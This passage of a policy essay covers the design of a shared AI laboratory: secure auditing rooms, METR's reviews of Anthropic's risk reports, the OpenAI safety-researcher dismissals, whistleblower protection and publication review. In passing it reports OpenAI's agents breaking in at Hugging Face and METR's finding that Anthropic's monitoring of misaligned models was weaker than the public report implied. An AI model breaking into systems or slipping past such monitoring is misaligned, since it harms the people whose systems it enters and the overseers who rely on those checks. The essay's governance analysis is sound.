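Volkov and colleagues propose letting auditors work with the weights in the kind of shielded room that intelligence agencies use. Auditors would hand over their phones and other belongings at the door, guards would protect the room, and staff would regularly search it for hidden devices. Inside, the auditors could run whatever analysis they like.

Two leaks prompted the proposal. In January 2024, a model with 70 billion weights that the French company Mistral had shared with a few other firms appeared online, apparently through an employee of one of them. Meta's LLaMA model, intended for approved researchers and partners, had leaked a week after its announcement. Both leaks show what can happen when a recipient has the file on its own machines, though neither came from an audit.

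They also suggest a milder measure, a locked-down laptop with no usable ports that shows the auditor a session running on the laboratory's computers. She could still photograph the screen, but stealing weights this way would be very slow. A screen of 4,000 characters can show about 3 kilobytes of encoded data, so at one photograph per second she would need about 18 months without a break to copy a model compressed to 144 gigabytes. A single photograph might be enough to steal a training method, though, and nobody would know who else was with her when she worked at home.

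Remote access is good enough for auditors' queries and approved programs, as it is for members' own researchers. Auditors who need to explore the weights freely or read unpublished methods should come to the room. Volkov and colleagues think such rooms can easily be cost-effective in cities with many AI researchers, but they leave open whether working in one would slow auditors by 20 percent or by a factor of ten. Good auditors would probably refuse to come if the slowdown were tenfold.

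Access to a room on the host's territory also depends on the host's goodwill, because the host can deny an inspector a visa or bar foreigners overnight with an export order. The members could build a second shielded room in another country and connect locked-down terminals there to the central machines. The weights would stay in one place, but traffic to the second room would have to count towards the cap on outgoing data.

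### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has given an outside evaluator more access than most companies have, and the terms of that access have changed quickly. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's risk assessment. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR also examined what Anthropic had removed from the public version. Three reviews from this autumn show that the terms still vary considerably.

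| Published in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September: Mythos 5.1's research abilities | Ten business days of queries, company figures, one interview | Could review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
| 20 October: risk from misaligned models | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact it or veto publication | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
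| 5 November: AI's effect on the speed of research | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, had been low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of its public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion outside readers could not have reached themselves.

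The November work was more thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it from 12 August to 29 October and took no payment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

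According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed evidence that it thought could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence behind them, and list what it could and couldn't discuss. Such statements are informative because they differ from case to case. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that no redacted material had been important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted.

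The access was useful even with heavy redaction. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it considered a figure above two plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. After reading that version, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk.

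On 4 December Anthropic refused to give a British House of Commons committee METR's unredacted report. In its letter to the committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepted that withholding the full report makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on evaluators' private judgement at all. The study of how people could lose control of AI is so new that auditors have no settled methods to apply, and she doubts that anyone can develop safety standards from evidence the public can't see. The November assessment supports her point. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

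More than one outside party could examine the evidence, though publishing all of it would defeat the purpose of a closed laboratory. Two evaluators could study it separately and publish their conclusions on the same day. Members' delegates, or a few legislators, could read the full report in a secure room without taking a copy, as IAEA inspectors do with sensitive designs. An arbiter accepted by both sides should also approve the redactions. In November Anthropic decided for itself what information would help its rivals. It may well have decided honestly, but a company in that position can also hide information that is only embarrassing.

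### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The terms of an inspection also have to cover what staff may say. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Later reports named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but did not say what the information was.

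The researchers dispute this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three said in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly. OpenAI answered that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

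Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules were. The three may have passed on something the investigation didn't need, or OpenAI may have punished them for being too helpful. Either way, other employees have good reason to tell evaluators as little as possible.

### Who decides what staff may say

If managers decide what stays secret, they can use secrecy to hide their own mistakes. Evaluators are biased toward disclosure, because they want to know everything and lose little if a method leaks. Individual researchers shouldn't have to decide alone, since they could lose their jobs if they guess wrong.

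Members should ideally agree before each inspection on a written list of what staff can share. Staff could discuss test results, incidents and safety decisions freely with the named evaluators. They would need permission to discuss unpublished training methods, and would never hand over keys or weights. Two officers from different members would answer requests within two working days, and the evaluator could publish the number of refusals. Anyone who followed the list in good faith would be safe from discipline, even if the list later proved too generous.

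The laboratory should also keep a record of interviews, but managers shouldn't sit in on them. A researcher is unlikely to criticise the monitoring system in front of the person who runs it. If the subject is secret, an officer from another member could attend, or the evaluator could submit her notes for review afterwards.

### A protected reporting channel

Some concerns will arise when no evaluator is present, and others will be about the inspection itself. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims about AI. These methods need no new technology, but people who report concerns need protection.

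Existing law only partly protects people who disclose trade secrets to report wrongdoing or danger. The American trade secrets act shields someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Independent evaluators are usually neither officials nor lawyers, and a dangerous model may not break any law. The EU directive is broader, excusing a disclosure that exposes wrongdoing in the general public interest, but an employee has to find out in court whether she qualified. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to state or federal authorities or within the company, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

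A shared laboratory needs a reporting channel that works in every member's country. The person who receives reports should answer to the members' council, because a complaint might be about a manager or the host. That person also needs clearance for every compartment. Otherwise, a researcher would have to either make a report too vague to investigate or breach a confidentiality agreement.

The channel could easily conflict with the laboratory's defences against insiders, because monitoring software may flag a researcher who gathers files for a complaint as a possible thief. She should be able to name the files and let the recipient retrieve them, so that she never has to make copies. A real thief then couldn't use the channel as an excuse, because the protection wouldn't extend to someone who uploaded 500 documents to a personal account. Only the recipient should see who used the channel.

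Reports need deadlines too. The recipient might acknowledge each one within a week and decide on it within 30 days. After that, the researcher could take it to a short list of regulators and evaluators named in advance. Without that option, a researcher who felt ignored might go to a newspaper, which can't protect training methods as well as a cleared regulator can.

Retaliation is harder to prevent when researchers are on loan. Even if the laboratory promises not to punish a researcher, her home institute might recall her. The founding agreement should therefore bind the members as employers. If a member recalls or dismisses a researcher within a year of her making a report, the agreement should suspend that decision until a panel from other members has reviewed it. A treaty organisation that is immune from national courts also needs an outside tribunal to hear staff complaints. Many such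 organisations already accept the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which ruled in 2003 that the OPCW had unlawfully removed its director-general, José Bustani, after pressure from the United States. The tribunal awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back.

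## Deciding what to publish

Once a paper or a weight file is public, anyone can use it and nobody can take it back, whereas an inspector sees a laboratory's secrets under agreed limits. A shared laboratory that publishes too much gives rivals its members' advantage and may help people who want to do harm. If it publishes too little, it loses the outside critics who would find its mistakes, and governments will struggle to explain to taxpayers what they are paying for.

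### The case for each side

In 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that developers should train smaller models on more data. This corrected a rule that OpenAI researchers had published two years earlier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates the gain from the correction at a factor of 3.7. OpenAI might have found the error itself, but because it had published the rule, a competitor found the error and published the correction.

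That is a good argument for openness from everyone's point of view except DeepMind's. If efficiency doubles every eight months, a 3.7-fold gain equals about 15 months of ordinary progress, and DeepMind gave it to all its rivals at once.

Openness also helps with recruitment. Academics on loan need publications to get their next job, and a laboratory that forbids publishing will lose some of the best candidates to one that allows it. Openness makes the laboratory more legitimate, since citizens can judge a public body only if they know what it does. It also spreads the benefits, because a small member may have no use for a secret training method but may have plenty of universities and companies that could use a published one.

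The main reasons for secrecy are misuse, competition and the trust of member companies. Misuse can be serious even when a method looks modest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques that improve a model after its main training, because they are cheap enough for a small team, or even one person, to apply to a model anyone can download. Publication also gives away the members' lead, and companies that brought their own methods to the laboratory will stop contributing if those methods appear in its papers.

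### Weights, methods, safety results and test data

These arguments apply very differently to different kinds of material, so a single rule would be a mistake. The table is a reasonable starting point for a laboratory that trains frontier models.

| Material | Usual treatment | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Secret while the model is among the most capable | Release once equally capable models are freely available |
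| Methods | Publish most; hold a short list until a fixed date | Methods that would mainly help attackers stay secret |
| Safety results | Publish promptly | Attacks that work on models in use, and results that reveal a valuable method |
| Evaluation data | Publish scores and procedures; keep the test questions | Publish old questions once a new test replaces them, unless they contain dangerous information |

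Weights need the most caution, because publishing them gives everyone what a thief would get. But publishing them also lets outsiders examine the model thoroughly and members run it even if the host cuts them off. Withholding the weights achieves little if the new model, after cheap retraining, would help an attacker no more than models people can already download.

A laboratory can also release weights in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released four versions of its GPT-2 language model over nine months, from the smallest to the largest, and found no strong evidence of misuse along the way. But two graduate students trained and released their own copy of the largest version about two months before OpenAI released the original. Staged release gives a laboratory time to look for problems, but how much time depends partly on how soon others reproduce the model.

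Whether to publish a method depends on who could use it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that some of the most important advances save far more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. For example, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that in experiments, replacing an older kind of network with a modern one made training 6.3 times as efficient at a tiny scale and 26 times as efficient with a computing budget 30 times larger. Publishing a method like that mostly helps rivals with plenty of chips, whereas publishing a trick for improving finished models helps almost everyone, including people with bad intentions.

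Safety results are the easiest to share, because a member loses little when a rival's model becomes less likely to deceive its users. But some safety research also makes models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback improved both safety and usefulness, so a laboratory that had discovered it in secret could have argued for publishing it or for withholding it. I expect disputes about such results to be the most common kind, so the laboratory should at least not treat a "safety" label as enough to settle them.

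If test questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, which would make the scores much less informative. If a laboratory keeps most of the questions private, outsiders can still check a good deal as long as it publishes how it ran the test, a few sample questions and the full results.

### Why CERN can publish everything

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. It also says that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The laboratory's open-science policy now goes further and requires that everyone can read and reuse CERN publications immediately.

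Open publication suits particle physics because a rival who reads every CERN paper still doesn't have a 27-kilometre collider. The members can give away their results and keep the machine, which is the scarce resource. In AI, a reader with enough chips can start using a published method the next day, and if the laboratory publishes the weights, she doesn't even need to train a model.

Excluding military work was also easy for CERN, because the Higgs boson has no known military use. It is much harder for an AI laboratory. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so the laboratory couldn't avoid military matters just by turning down certain projects.

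Physicists need outside checks on their results. Two separate teams at CERN announced the Higgs boson together in 2012, and each result made the other more believable. AI researchers need such checks too, and outside checking is the part of the CERN model that transfers best. But CERN's large experiments generally wait about five years after collecting their detailed data before they start to publish it, so that the physicists who built the detectors can use it first.

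A "CERN for AI" that copied CERN's publication clause would be promising much more than CERN did, because a member could argue that trained weights are "results" and demand their release. A laboratory that did only safety research, or worked only on models well behind the frontier, could probably accept the clause. One that trained frontier models would have to drop it, and its founders should stop using CERN's openness as a selling point.

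A middle course is to delay publication. The agreement behind ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that the EU, the United States, China, Russia and others are building in France, requires scientific results to be published after a reasonable delay, so that the inventors can protect them first. This works better for patents than for trade secrets, because publishing a trade secret ends its protection, however long the delay. An AI laboratory would have to base the delay on how long the secret stays valuable, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say can be anything from weeks to years.

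### The weapons laboratories and the Rudman report

The American nuclear weapons laboratories have long done open and secret science side by side. In March 1999, amid allegations that China had stolen warhead designs, President Clinton asked his intelligence advisers to examine the laboratories' security. A four-person panel under Warren Rudman, a former senator, spent 90 days on the review and interviewed more than 100 people.

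The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) concluded that the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, embodied "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst". The guards and fences were mostly good. The failures were in the handling of people and information:

- Background checks could take years, and the backlog ran to tens of thousands.
- Staff periodically had to declare thousands of classified documents lost.
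- Foreign scientists on temporary assignment sometimes supervised employees with security clearances.
- Reports on security went everywhere except to someone responsible for it.

Reviewers had been describing these problems for more than 25 years. Officials had learned to wait out each reform, which was easy in a department with nine secretaries in 22 years. The panel doubted that the department could reform itself and wanted a new agency, partly or wholly independent, to run the weapons work.

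The report was more careful about the damage. It found no conclusive proof of how much foreign spies had taken, and concluded that both the alarming claims and the reassurances went beyond the evidence. It also praised the programme for foreign visitors and urged the weapons laboratories to keep up their unclassified contacts with other scientists. One objection to the report was that it relied on unnamed witnesses. Rudman told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that he had promised them anonymity, and that two people had taken notes but nobody had kept transcripts.

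Congress created the partly independent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, within months. The department also tightened its rules on its own initiative. In May 2000 two computer hard drives with nuclear secrets went missing at Los Alamos, then reappeared in an area that investigators had already searched twice. The panel's chairman complained that the department had done little about his report, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

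### What the reforms did to research

The energy secretary then asked John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, to lead a second inquiry, this time into science as well as security. In 2002 his Commission on Science and Security reported that the department's policies risked harming both. Hamre wrote in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that many of the new measures were misguided or misapplied, that morale had fallen, and that the department had imposed the rules even on laboratories that did no secret work.

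The worst damage was to trust. Security staff thought scientists couldn't be relied on without detailed rules, and scientists thought the rules existed to show compliance and did little to protect secrets. Yet the commission had met no scientist who thought protecting secrets was unimportant, and no security officer who thought scientists should avoid outside colleagues. The two groups disagreed about which secrets mattered and how to guard them.

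The reorganisation had even made security worse in one respect. The department and its new agency each had a counterintelligence programme with its own chief, so information about a possible spy could end up split between the two programmes.

Nobody seems to have measured how much research was lost to the crackdown. The commission relied on interviews and visits, and the crackdown coincided with the prosecution of Wen Ho Lee, which would have hurt morale anyway. Lab Manager's *Strained Relations Between NNSA and National Security Laboratories Threatens Quality of Science* reports that, years later, a National Research Council committee was still warning that poor relations between the laboratories and their overseers threatened the quality of the work. There is therefore fairly good evidence that badly designed security harms research, but it gives shared laboratories no figure for how much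 harm to expect.

Hamre advised protecting the small "islands" of secret work well and leaving the surrounding "ocean" of ordinary science alone. The commission also wanted each laboratory's director to be responsible for both science and security. A shared laboratory could easily give its director both responsibilities from the start. If one office is responsible only for preventing leaks and another only for producing results, they will probably end up in the same conflict.

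### Drawing a line around a few secrets

American advisers had reached a similar view 20 years earlier. A National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied whether Soviet access to American science justified tighter controls. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that much technology had reached the Soviet Union, but very little of it through universities or open publication. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", meaning staying ahead, to security by secrecy.

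Corson's panel divided university research into three parts. Most of it should be completely open, a little should be classified, and a narrow grey area between them might need mild restrictions. To fall into the grey area, a technology had to meet all four of these tests:

1. It is developing quickly, and basic science soon turns into applications.
2. It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
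3. Getting it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near future.
4. The United States is the only source, or the other sources guard it equally well.

Much of frontier AI passes the first two tests easily. The fourth is the most useful to a shared laboratory because it rules out guarding a method that another developer has already published or is about to publish. Methods fail this test more often than researchers inside a laboratory expect, because the researchers know how hard their own discovery was but not how close others are to making it.

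President Reagan turned part of this into policy with NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists would ordinarily publish. Such research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and where national security requires control, the government should classify it. Agencies must consider this before awarding a grant, so that researchers don't learn years into a project that their work is classified.

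The directive allows other restrictions that American statutes provide for, such as export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* criticised this at the time as a loophole the administration had left itself. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, later noted that the export rules seem to conflict with the directive's principles.

In *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), a study for the National Science Foundation, JASON thought it neither feasible nor desirable for the government to restrict whole fields. It gave the example of AI, which runs through biology, chemistry, engineering and social science, so nobody could say where the restricted part began. JASON recommended "high walls" around narrowly defined areas and warned against intermediate labels such as "controlled unclassified information", which by then had 125 categories. *JASON Urges Caution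 in Adding New Research Security Controls* (Taylor, 2024) reports that the group's next study on the subject kept to this view and proposed reviewing risks project by project.

These studies were about universities, where publication is normal. A frontier laboratory's work is closer to the proprietary research that NSDD-189 leaves out, so the studies don't prove that a laboratory should publish most of it. But their advice on keeping secrets also applies well to laboratories. A short list of secrets that everyone understands is easier to defend than a vague category that grows each year, and researchers are more likely to respect it.

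### What is a secret worth?

A rough calculation helps to decide what belongs on the list. At the pace Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, one halving of the necessary computing power every eight months, a method that doubles efficiency puts the laboratory eight months ahead of a rival that lacks it. Suppose that secrecy slows all of the laboratory's research by 20 percent for a year, which costs 2.4 months. The laboratory still comes out ahead:

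8 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 months.

This looks like a clear win for secrecy, but it depends on several assumptions that could easily be wrong.

**Rivals may find the method anyway.** If the chance of that within the year is *p*, the expected gain is 8 × (1 − *p*) − 2.4 months, which falls to zero when *p* is 70 percent. An estimate of 70 percent doesn't seem high for an idea that several laboratories are already close to.

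Most methods bring smaller gains. A method that improves efficiency by 10 percent is worth only about 1.1 months, which is less than the time lost by keeping it secret. Secrecy breaks even at an improvement of 23 percent.

The slowdown recurs every year, and after three years and four months it has used up the whole eight months. After that, secrecy benefits the laboratory only if it keeps finding new methods worth protecting.

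**The pace may have changed.** If the whole field moves faster, a doubling of efficiency gives a shorter lead. Estimates made since the one used in the RAND study differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that sources disagree by an order of magnitude. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds a gain of about 3.5 times a year, including improvements made after the main training run. Epoch AI's essay gives a guess of ten times a year, with a likely range from two to 50. The fastest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls.

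| Estimate | Gain per year | Halving time | Doubling efficiency, minus 2.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, for large training runs | 2.2 times | 10.4 months | +8.0 months |
| The figure Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite | 2.8 times | 8 months | +5.6 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 6.6 months | +4.2 months |
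| Epoch AI | 10 times | 3.6 months | +1.2 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | 2 months | −0.4 months |

The answer changes sign at 32 times a year, well inside Epoch AI's range. At Epoch AI's best guess of ten times, secrecy is still better, but only if the chance that rivals find the method is below about a third. All of these numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI points out that researchers often have to guess how much computing power a model used, and that much of the measured progress may come from better data or larger training runs. A laboratory should therefore treat a result within a month or two of zero as a tie.

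The calculation also assumes that research proceeds at a steady pace. AI now does part of the research, and in Tadepalli's simulations this led to self-sustaining acceleration 49 percent of the time. If research accelerates this way, a lead of a few months could become very large, but so could the setback from losing 2.4 months to security rules.

A more basic problem is that the calculation treats whether to publish a method and how strictly to protect it as a single decision. A laboratory that doesn't publish a method loses some outside criticism and some recruits. The 20 percent slowdown in research comes from strict security, which lowers the chance that the unpublished method leaks.

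In the illustrative figures, compartments cut the yearly chance that a given method leaks from 26 to 8 percent. For a method worth eight months, that saves 0.18 × 8, or about 1.4 months, which is less than the 2.4 months lost to slower research. Strict security for the whole laboratory isn't worthwhile to protect one such method. If only 30 of the 300 researchers work under the strict rules, however, the average slowdown is 2 percent and the loss is about a week. Strict security is then clearly worthwhile, as long as the method needs only 30 people.

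### The dispute over lost productivity

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security measures that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture were very controversial among the experts who advised RAND. Both sides mostly accepted that strict security would do this harm and that strong attackers made it necessary, but they never agreed on whether the protection was worth the harm in a particular organisation.

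Specialists' views seem to have depended partly on their professional background. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray signals were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. Each group was judging by the attackers it knew. Intelligence officers have seen operations that most companies never hear about, but their organisations don't have to ship a product before a competitor does.

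The decision depends mainly on how much the insights are worth and how much the rules slow people down. RAND deliberately left each organisation to judge the value of its insights, and nobody has good numbers for the slowdown. A shared laboratory could collect some by introducing a strict rule in two teams before the others, then comparing how many experiments the two groups finish and how many people ask to transfer. With so few teams the result would be noisy, but still better than the invented 20 percent in the calculation above.

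### A review procedure

Publication review first appears at level 4 of RAND's insight scale, but a shared laboratory needs some version of it at a much lower level, because a paper can reveal one member's secrets to all the others. For its grey area, Corson's panel proposed that the author send the manuscript to the publisher and the government at the same time. The government would have 60 days to ask for changes but no power to order them. A laboratory that holds other people's trade secrets needs the power to block publication, so it also needs limits on how that power is used.

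Suppose a researcher on loan from a university has found a way to detect when a model hides its true reasoning. Her draft mentions a training setting that belongs to a member company.

1. Before the project begins, its leader and a security officer label it open or restricted. She therefore knew from the start that her work was open and that she could expect to publish it.
2. She sends in the draft. Reviewers have ten working days for an open project and 30 for a restricted one. If they miss the deadline on an open project, she may publish. A restricted paper goes straight to appeal.
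3. Three people review it: a scientist who knows the subject, a security specialist, and someone from a member with no stake in the result. The company sees the passage about its method and may object to that passage only.
4. The reviewers can approve the paper, cut specific details, or hold it until a stated date. Here they cut the setting and approve the rest, after checking that other scientists can still test the main claim.
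5. If she disagrees, she has ten working days to appeal to three new people, including one scientist from outside the laboratory. They decide within 20 working days.

Reviewers should be able to withhold something only if publishing it would give an attacker serious help beyond what is already public, reveal a member's own method, weaken the laboratory's security, or give away a listed method that rivals are unlikely to find soon. They should not be able to withhold work because it is embarrassing or disagrees with a member government's policy.

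The number of reviewers needed to hold a paper should depend on the reason for holding it. One reviewer's concern about serious misuse should be enough to hold the paper until the appeal panel has looked at it, because publishing a dangerous method is irreversible, whereas a mistaken delay sets the paper back a few months. Holding a paper to protect a commercial lead should require a majority of reviewers.

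Reviewers will tend to be too cautious, because people blame them for a leak but rarely notice a paper that was never published. To counter this, every decision to hold a paper should expire, perhaps after six months, unless the reviewers renew it with new reasons. The laboratory should also publish yearly figures on how many papers it held, why and for how long, much as Corson's panel wanted the government to do with its own restrictions.

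The same review has to cover talks, blog posts and code, with shorter deadlines. Speakers should also decide beforehand what they won't discuss, since they are more likely to accidentally reveal something confidential when answering questions than in their slides.

Decisions to release weights should stay with the member states rather than go to the reviewers. The reviewers also shouldn't decide whether to publish outside evaluators' reports. Publication should follow the terms agreed before the inspection, because otherwise the laboratory could use its publication office to suppress criticism.

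When a safety paper describes an attack that also works on other developers' models, the laboratory should warn those developers privately and publish after a fixed period, perhaps the 90 days that many security researchers allow for fixing software flaws. If a developer hasn't fixed the problem by then, the laboratory can leave out the details that would let someone copy the attack, but it should still disclose that the problem exists.
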